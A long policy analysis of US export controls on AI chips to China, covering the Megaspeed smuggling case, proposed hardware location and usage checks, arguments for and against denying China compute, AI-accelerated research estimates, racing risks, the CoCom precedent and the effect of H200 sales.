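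Federal investigators had been investigating Megaspeed for two years by then. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarised the timeline in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges had been reported by late November 2026. The New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had abruptly stopped an investigation after Nvidia intervened. Both accounts could be true if Commerce dropped its own inquiry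 while Justice continued.

Officials disagreed about whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted for a year for fear of escalating the trade war with China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room in early November. Commerce denied that the conversation took place. Bessent then complained publicly. Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's Office had favoured a listing for months, but Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026). Of those four, only the Pentagon and the State Department always sit on the committee that decides.

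Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that Huang resigned on 12 November, having come under pressure over an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whose company had been a large Nvidia customer. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that he had been a key advocate of selling chips to China and that the revelations called that strategy into question.

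The policy changed within two weeks. The administration announced its restrictions on rented compute on 16 November, and Commerce attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, AsiaOne reported. A week later, BIS added companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say any had occurred.

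Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, a day after President Trump called for his return. Trump said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue investigating its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Independent directors are still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. Nvidia has set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

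Huang answered questions from two House committees in private on 1 December. In an opening statement, he denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). According to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans, he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. He also no longer denied that smuggling happens, although in 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, whose leaders from both parties demanded stricter treatment of sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott,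 said he would require Nvidia to preserve all relevant documents.

### What proposed checks could detect

Location checks would help find smuggled chips. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in China. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

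If Megaspeed's chips had this feature, it could quickly show which ones were still in Malaysia. A chip that stopped replying would justify an inspection, though it might only be switched off or broken. But location checks wouldn't show who was using a chip, so one in Malaysia that was rented to a Chinese customer would still pass.

Governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, owners and purposes, as banks do. ChinaTalk argues that without such a requirement, the US government cannot know how China uses rented compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these checks feasible in the near term but notes that a customer can divide its work among several companies or countries so that no single provider sees the whole project. The November 2026 rule requires data centres to check for Chinese ownership, but they may struggle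 to trace it through a chain of holding companies. C4ADS could establish only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Data centres could also report what their chips are doing. They already record how many chips of each type a customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. It might also do little to help police the exemption for recommender systems, since companies train those too. Power records alone are even cruder, because a climate simulation can look much like an AI training run.

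Meters inside the chips would be harder to tamper with and could count calculations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. They would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

### The effect on the balance of compute

By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling and rentals together roughly double China's share of the world's compute, from 7 to 14 percent. Even if Epoch AI's highest figure for smuggling and ChinaTalk's highest for rentals were both correct, China's share would be just under a quarter.

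Under the earlier formula, a doubling of compute still shortens the capability lag by a little over three months, which is a large effect when the whole lag is only four to eight months. But the formula assumes that all compute is equally useful for training, and much of this compute is probably less useful. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far too few to train a frontier model. Large batches are more useful, and the servers in the Supermicro case had more computing power than all of Horinger.

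Smuggling is likely to matter less as China makes more chips of its own. Huawei's expected output for 2026 exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. Rentals give Chinese developers more compute than smuggling does, and American officials can restrict them without finding hidden chips. If the November rule ended rentals altogether, Chinese developers would lose more than a third of their compute, over twice what they would lose if smuggling stopped and the chips already smuggled disappeared.

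## The case for denial

Closing the gaps in the chip controls would take money, staff and diplomatic effort, which makes sense only if denial is worth pursuing in the first place. The argument that it is has four premises:

1. Compute largely determines how capable a country's AI is.
2. China cannot replace the chips and machines it is unable to buy soon enough to matter.
3. A lead in AI brings military, intelligence or economic advantages.
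4. Those advantages are worth more than the costs of denial.

Advocates broadly accept all four but emphasise different ones. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Gregory Allen called the gap in computing resources almost certainly America's largest advantage over China. Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers the controls on chipmaking machines the most important. McGuire, in a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, concentrates on hardware and argues that the controls should stay because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026) told another Senate committee that compute would probably decide the competition, and dwelt on what AI could do for armies and for governments that want to control individuals.

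Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the strongest claims for denial. The company expects AI that can transform economies and shift the balance of power to arrive by 2028. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and Chinese distillation of American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because Chinese developers compete with it.

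### What Chinese executives say about chips

Some of the best evidence that compute matters comes from Chinese companies. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He also estimated that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Allen quotes all these remarks. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or excuse a weak product, but companies' actions also suggest that they need American chips. Chinese buyers have paid smugglers for them, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia to get access to them.

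Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s, which seems to weaken the case for denial, may reflect the government's priorities more than Chinese developers' needs. In June 2026 Feith suggested that some officials wanted to make developers rely on Huawei, while others might be holding out for better American chips or already getting them by other routes.

Chinese models have stayed within about four to eight months of American ones on broad tests, with perhaps a tenth of the compute, which is harder for advocates of denial to explain. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. It also argues that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of compute, because researchers find them by running experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments.

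Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, an 11-fold gap corresponds to a lag of ln 11 / ln 12 years, or just under 12 months. A 24-month lag would require a 144-fold gap. The compute advantage alone would therefore give the United States a lead only at the bottom of Anthropic's range, and only if distillation stops. A longer lead would require faster research.

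### Huawei before and after 2020

In August 2018 Huawei announced a 7-nanometre phone processor, and phones containing it went on sale weeks after Apple's first 7-nanometre iPhones. By mid-2019 Huawei had a 7-nanometre AI chip, made by TSMC, while Nvidia did not sell one until 2020. Then the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei could no longer meet demand. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, but the first Trump administration blocked the sale. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might otherwise be at or near the level of the world's best.

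Huawei was competitive before the restrictions and fell well behind after them, which is good evidence that China can't quickly replace what it loses. But Huawei might have fallen behind even without the restrictions, because Nvidia had more mature software and invested heavily as demand for AI grew.

Critics reply that denial speeds up China's efforts to make its own chips. Allen accepts that the restrictions made Chinese leaders and companies more determined to do so, but distinguishes that determination from the ability to succeed. China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the machines that make them, and Tesla helped train the Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors. He also cites a 2024 Bernstein Research review, which he reads as showing that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended mainly on the technology's complexity, not on how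 tightly the United States controlled it. These comparisons show that selling freely to China doesn't keep it dependent, but not how fast its chip industry would have grown without controls.

How much the controls help depends on when AI will matter most. Forecasts of Chinese chip production are fairly consistent up to 2028, the year discussed in Anthropic's paper, but much less certain for the 2030s. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, pointed out in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, Ding argues, the benefits of the controls shrink and the risk of encouraging an independent Chinese chip industry matters more.

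### Military uses, with and without large data centres

Feith gave two recent examples of what he called personalised warfare. On the first night of its 12-day war with Iran in 2025, Israel struck dozens of individual military and nuclear leaders. Ukraine launched drones from deep inside Russia to hit strategic aircraft on the ground. Feith expects countries that master this kind of precision, in attack and defence, to have enormous advantages.

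But a drone doesn't need a large data centre to find an aircraft, and even the biggest AI models take few chips to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each is stored in half a byte, as in the compressed formats developers often use, one copy takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight H200s each. The 10,000 H200s that Tencent received in 2026 could run 625 such copies. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Export controls can't stop an army from using models its country's companies have already trained.

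Export controls might still delay China's access to better models and limit how many copies it can run at once. This matters most in cyber operations, where a more capable model can find weaknesses that others miss. Anthropic's example is its Mythos Preview, which can discover software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. With Mythos, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed those flaws. Ding grants this claim some validity but notes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws are ambiguous, and doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

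The two also disagree about how quickly AI can be put to use. Anthropic says that a government could field a new capability in weeks. In ChinAI, Ding traces this claim to a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine and argues that earlier general-purpose technologies spread far more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Both can be right about different uses. Hackers can use a new model the day they get it, but an army reorganising its supply system around AI has to retrain people, rewrite procedures and replace equipment. The case for an immediate military advantage is therefore much stronger for hacking and espionage than for armed forces as a whole.

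### What a lead of months can achieve

The Internet Governance Project, a group of academic researchers, finds it hard to imagine that a lead of six or nine months could decide a conflict between the United States and China. It points out that in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States had faster chips, better intelligence and more precise bombs, but could neither make the Iranian government surrender nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

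The example is a useful warning, because the American lead over Iran was far greater than any likely lead over China. But it concerns political aims, which superior weapons often fail to achieve. Feith's example of the Israeli strikes on Iran shows that a technical advantage can still let a country do a great deal of damage in one night. An advocate of denial only needs to show that the United States would be more secure with the lead than without it.

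The Internet Governance Project also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and ultimate power for the winner. Anthropic agrees that the contest has no finish line. In that case, a lead has lasting value only if its holder can use it to gain something that remains after the rival catches up. Cyber defence is one example, since a flaw fixed during the lead stays fixed. The analyst scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos about 11 months after its limited release, which would give defenders that long to make repairs. Anthropic also hopes that foreign customers and governments will build their systems around American AI while it is clearly the best. But customers can switch, and many already use cheaper Chinese models.

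### When AI speeds up AI research

A small lead could also last if it sped up the next advance. An American company with the best model could use it to develop a better one, then use that to develop the next. Evidence for part of this process became much stronger in November 2026.

METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for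 about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

These estimates are uncertain. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

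OpenAI's measurements, published the same month, show how uneven the automation is. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing code for running models. The agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000.

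Research could accelerate much more from here, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why faster work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

speed of research = √(labour × compute for experiments).

Growth in training compute has not sped up enough to explain METR's result, so Cotra estimated that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. With the same compute, researchers must do four times as much work to double the speed of algorithmic progress and nine times as much to triple it, which implies a four- to ninefold increase in research labour. Cotra's estimate rises to about tenfold because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's employees informally put their own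 increase at about 12 times.

In this model, a shortage of chips does more harm once AI does the research. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute but equally good human researchers would work at √(1/10), or 32 percent, of its rival's speed. If AI systems did most of the research, the company would also have only a tenth as much labour, because those systems run on compute too, and its speed would fall to 10 percent. It could partly make up for this by copying its rival's discoveries, as Chinese companies have done so far.

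Whether the American lead grows depends on how much Chinese developers speed up too. Suppose a Chinese company trails an American one by 8 points on Epoch's index and both gain 14 points a year, so the Chinese company is about seven months behind. If only the American company doubles its pace, the gap after a year will be 22 points. The Chinese company will then need another 19 months to reach the level its rival has reached by then, although the usual backward-looking measure will put it only about nine months behind. If both double their pace, the gap will remain at 8 points and the lag will shrink to three and a half months.

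METR's study can't show which of these is happening, because it covered only one American company. Chinese developers have capable agents of their own, and Anthropic says they also use American models to speed up their research. For the American lead to compound, the United States would probably have to restrict Chinese developers' access to its best models as well as its chips.

### What denial costs, and why advocates accept it

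Allen uses a thought experiment about nuclear submarines to answer the usual objections to denial, that it costs American companies sales and pushes China towards self-sufficiency. If the United States offered to sell the submarines to China, American shipyards would earn more money for research, and China might have less reason to build its own. But hardly anyone would approve the sale, because China would still copy the technology and support its own shipyards, and its navy would have American submarines in the meantime.

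The example shows that revenue doesn't always justify an export, but it applies to chips only if they are as important to security as submarines. Chips also have a vast civilian market, so refusing to sell them costs far more. Feith makes the more direct commercial argument that chips sold to China help its companies train better models and build stronger cloud services, which then compete with American ones in other countries. The United States could therefore gain chip sales while losing a larger market for AI.

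### The risks of racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue against trying to win at all, because a country racing to build AI more intelligent than humans risks being overtaken, starting a war, or losing control of the AI.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. Rivals can't count each other's AI capabilities as they can missiles, so both may expect to win. A country might also attack to prevent its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They consider an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The prospect of a compounding lead therefore makes denial more valuable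 to the United States, but also gives China more reason to fear it. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes most of the best chips and China claims the island as its own.

The risk of losing control of advanced AI comes from haste. Developers don't yet have reliable ways to make it pursue the goals they intend, and a company that skips safety work can move faster. Anthropic cites this risk in arguing for a large lead. If Chinese companies are close behind, it says, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending extra time on safety.

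Rendall and colleagues reply that nothing would oblige it to do so, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would have the right goals. American companies also compete with each other. When Kimi K3 came out, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index. Even if China is a year behind, a company in that position can't pause for six months unless its American competitors pause too, through an agreement or a law. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

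A government could in principle deny China chips and slow down at home, so the case against racing isn't automatically a case against denial. Denial might reduce the pressure to race by leaving fewer companies near the frontier, but it could also provoke China. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warn that it may start if it believes the United States is racing. Ding says tighter chip controls make cooperation on safety harder, especially if an agreement would depend on monitoring devices built into the chips. Advocates of denial have to count that as a drawback, even if they think a lead is worth it.

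### The precedent of CoCom

The United States and its allies denied technology to the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, operated from Paris from 1950 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Exceptions required unanimous agreement. The industrial list caused the most trouble because it included machine tools, computers and electronics that members wanted to sell. European governments had it shortened in 1954, after Korean War tensions had eased.

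Historians give CoCom mixed reviews. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, in *Western Economic Warfare 1947–1967* (1968), concluded that the broad early embargo had done little to hold back the Soviet economy or military. The narrower controls on advanced electronics have a better reputation, since the Soviet Union remained years behind in computers and chips. But Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) blames much of that lag on the Soviet system. Soviet planners chose to copy American chips, which kept them behind, and their factories had no large consumer market or technically advanced allies to work with. CoCom probably widened a gap that would have existed anyway.

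CoCom also failed to stop some sales. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. The United States learned of the sale only after the machines had arrived. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) found that allies cooperated best when Washington asked for controls on goods of clear military value and followed the same rules itself.

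During the Korean War, CoCom's members imposed a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and others followed. In the 1980s CoCom relaxed its export controls on China, which by then was a counterweight to Moscow.

China lacks most of the weaknesses that made the Soviet Union vulnerable. Its factories supply much of the world's electronics, and Allen notes that its home market is large enough for its chipmakers to achieve economies of scale without exporting. Foreign equipment suppliers also spent years training Chinese chipmakers. But the most advanced chips depend on far fewer suppliers than Soviet-era industrial goods did. CoCom had to police machine tools and computers from dozens of manufacturers, while a single Dutch company makes every EUV machine.

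## The case against denial

Critics of denial tend to make several arguments at once. In the Washington Examiner op-ed *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), Ron Wright, who co-founded a coalition of AI businesses, argues that chip sales to China pay for American research, that selling keeps developers on American technology, that restrictions have spurred on Huawei, and that scarce chips have taught Chinese developers to work efficiently. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some weaken others. If Chinese developers can manage with few chips, for example, selling them more will do less to keep them dependent.

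Wright accepts restrictions on the most sensitive technology, and the dispute is mainly about chips a generation or two behind the best. Many of those involved in the debate have something to gain. Jensen Huang, whose company makes those chips, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser when Trump approved H200 sales to China, argued that the world should build on American chips and software. Sacks is also a venture capitalist who invests in technology. Xi Jinping told the Dutch prime minister in March 2024 that no force could stop China's technological progress, and China benefits if foreign governments believe it.

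The Internet Governance Project, which does not sell chips, reaches much the same conclusion as Huang, though it notes that his view suits Nvidia. It also points to a commercial interest on the other side, since Micron, which competes with Chinese memory makers, has reportedly been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking technology.

### Whether sales to China pay for American research

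Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so extra sales can help pay for the next design. China provided an estimated 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before October 2022, according to RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025). The April 2025 restriction on the H20 led to a $5.5 billion write-off, according to Ahmed's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a further $8 billion in lost sales in a single quarter.

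The most detailed study of such losses is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists, and compares them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to listed customers.

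In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all 156 of them about $130 billion, according to the study's February 2025 revision. (The Internet Governance Project cites $158 billion.) Revenue fell 8.6 percent and employment 6.6 percent. Suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared further restrictions or illegal resale. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

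These are substantial costs, but the study did not measure research spending, and it found no significant fall in capital investment. Its data on share prices and company accounts end in 2022, so they mostly reflect restrictions on named customers, not the countrywide chip rule of October 2022. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 companies and found no negative effect on innovation, but it came out in 2024, which may have been too early to detect one. In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, modeled how lost Chinese sales would cut research at American chipmakers. But its scenario is a complete break with the Chinese market, which goes well beyond current policy.

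For Nvidia, the argument is weak as long as its suppliers can't keep up with demand, because it can use the capacity to make chips for other customers. In March 2026, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of Nvidia's newer chips through 2027 and still expected to fall short of demand. The argument is stronger for American companies with spare capacity, and it will apply to Nvidia too if the shortage ends.

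### Whether selling keeps developers on American technology

Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia chips using CUDA, the company's own software. They would have to adapt and retest much of that code to run it on Huawei's chips. Developers who use CUDA also report faults and share tools, which makes it more attractive to other developers. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's software, they will improve that software in the same way, and Huawei can eventually offer a better product in other countries. Wright says Chinese companies already sell packages of chips, cloud services and software abroad. Ahmed cites a report that Huawei's progress led the White House to allow H200 sales.

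Chinese developers have good reasons to stay with Nvidia. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. Many developers have also kept using Nvidia chips despite the restrictions, by buying smuggled ones or renting them abroad. Denial has therefore pushed fewer of them towards Huawei than one would expect from the rules, though stricter enforcement could push more.

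American sales also can't keep Chinese developers dependent if Beijing won't let them buy. In September 2025, a month after Washington allowed sales of the H20, Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). Washington's reversals on the H20 have given Beijing reason to distrust the supply. The Internet Governance Project argues that using a rival's dependence as a weapon gives the rival a reason to end that dependence. That is a good objection to new restrictions, but it also means Washington can't easily restore the dependence by lifting existing ones.

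### Whether a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market

A new chipmaker needs customers who will buy an inferior product while it improves. An American ban can create those customers by removing the better alternative. ITIF argued that the ban had achieved "exactly what China wanted", and pointed to Beijing's own order against Nvidia chips. But if Beijing is willing to keep Nvidia out itself, Chinese chipmakers have a protected market whatever Washington does.

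The best evidence that export controls stimulate Chinese research comes from a 2007 rule that restricted US exports of certain civilian goods the Chinese military could also use. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the ones BIS dropped.

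Companies that lost access increased their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled. But imports of the restricted goods fell by almost 90 percent from the United States and by 55 percent from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the difference. The rule seems to have caused both a shortage and more research, but patents do not show whether that research produced adequate replacements. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since BIS chose the exemptions partly by military importance and foreign availability. The result persisted, however, when the researchers matched similar companies.

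Studies of the Entity List disagree about its effect on Chinese companies' research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listing raised research intensity at Chinese manufacturers by 16.6 percent the following year, partly through government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared matched companies from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or intensity. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, without making companies significantly more likely to fail.

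Analysts often define research intensity as research spending divided by sales, so it can rise while research spending falls. If a company's sales fell by 58 percent and its research intensity rose by 16.6 percent, its research spending would be 0.42 × 1.166, or 49 percent of the original amount. The two figures come from different samples, so this calculation doesn't estimate what happened to any group of companies, but it shows how both results could be true while research shrank.

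Purchases are more direct evidence that China is replacing restricted foreign technology with domestic products. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, keeping their total number of suppliers about the same. According to the Internet Governance Project, Chinese manufacturers supplied less than 15 percent of China's chipmaking equipment before the US controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Since December 2025, factories seeking approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies.

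Some of this would have happened anyway. China's $47.5 billion chip fund of 2024 was its third round of state investment in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. China has also quickly expanded production of older types of chip, which the American rules largely leave alone. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China's capacity to make these chips grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025 and is now about half of the global total. The same report says that fear of new controls has encouraged Chinese buyers to switch to domestic chips, so this growth is also partly tied to American policy.

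A protected market also adds little to Huawei's AI chip sales at present, because Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP) concluded that American chips would add to China's supply rather than displace Chinese ones. That is probably right in the short term, but over several years imports could hurt Huawei by lowering the price it can charge and giving customers less reason to improve its software.

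### Whether scarcity leads to efficient, open models

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a shortage encouraging efficiency. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the company reportedly used a few thousand Nvidia H800 chips and reorganised how they shared work to compensate for the slow connections between them. A shortage can also encourage a company to release open-weight models, since customers can then run them on their own hardware. Outside developers may also improve the models.

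*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect on GitHub, where programmers share code. The study counted how often users "forked" a project, or made their own copy to use or change, in the weeks around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. For projects related to language models, average weekly forks rose by 0.143 in activity the study associated with China and by 0.012 in activity it associated with the United States. The study used other kinds of project as a comparison.

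The method has serious weaknesses. Jin and colleagues inferred the country from the time of day, and assigned everything up to hour 17 to China. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so the activity assigned to China probably includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. One of the four events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. Another, the revision of the controls on 2 December 2024, came about three weeks before DeepSeek released its V3 model, which could have caused a burst of copying.

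They also found that China published more papers on efficient computing, relative to the United States, after October 2022. But they counted papers without adjusting for each country's total, so the general growth of Chinese AI research could produce the same pattern. They present their results as associations and don't claim that the controls caused them.

Chinese laboratories may have reasons other than a chip shortage for releasing their models openly. Meta released its Llama models openly while it had plenty of chips, and open release can help any company win users from an established rival. The Chinese government was also promoting open-source technology years before the chip controls. Efficiency is easier to link to the shortage, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips, because American laboratories can adopt a published method and run it on far more of them. A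 shortage may make Chinese engineers better at using each chip and still leave them with worse models than they would have built with more chips.

### What the H200 could have added

China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled ones made up roughly a third of its total. ChinaTalk's figures, which exclude chips rented abroad, give 1.8 million. Each additional H200 would add about one H100-equivalent to the total.

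| H200s imported | What the number represents | Addition to China's stock | Share of Huawei's expected 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 for each of the ten approved companies | 5% | 11% |
| 600,000 | Chips held in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 30% | 68% |
| 890,000 | One estimate of the American cap | 45% | 101% |
| 2 million | Reported Chinese orders as of January 2026 | 100% | 227% |

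The H200's memory is 43 percent faster than the H100's, so the gain in capacity to run models could be larger.

The estimate of the cap comes from IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, which predicted that 890,000 chips would raise China's computing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most 356,000 chips, which is far below China's existing stock and close to one year's output as analysts then estimated it. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Epoch AI later put that output at 880,000. A large shipment would therefore still have mattered a great deal, but less than opponents of the sales predicted.

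Opponents also warned that the sales would take chips from American buyers. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), the Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that selling them would leave American buyers short. But producing more H200s required scarce memory and factory capacity. An H200 has six stacks of memory and Nvidia's newer B200 has eight of the same type, so the memory in 100,000 H200s is enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 units of computing power (0.75 × 2.3) for every unit that China gained.

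Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s by early March 2026. If memory limited production, making these chips delayed roughly 190,000 B200s. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) had also predicted that Chinese orders would compete with those of existing customers. The objection therefore applies much more to new chips than to the original stock.

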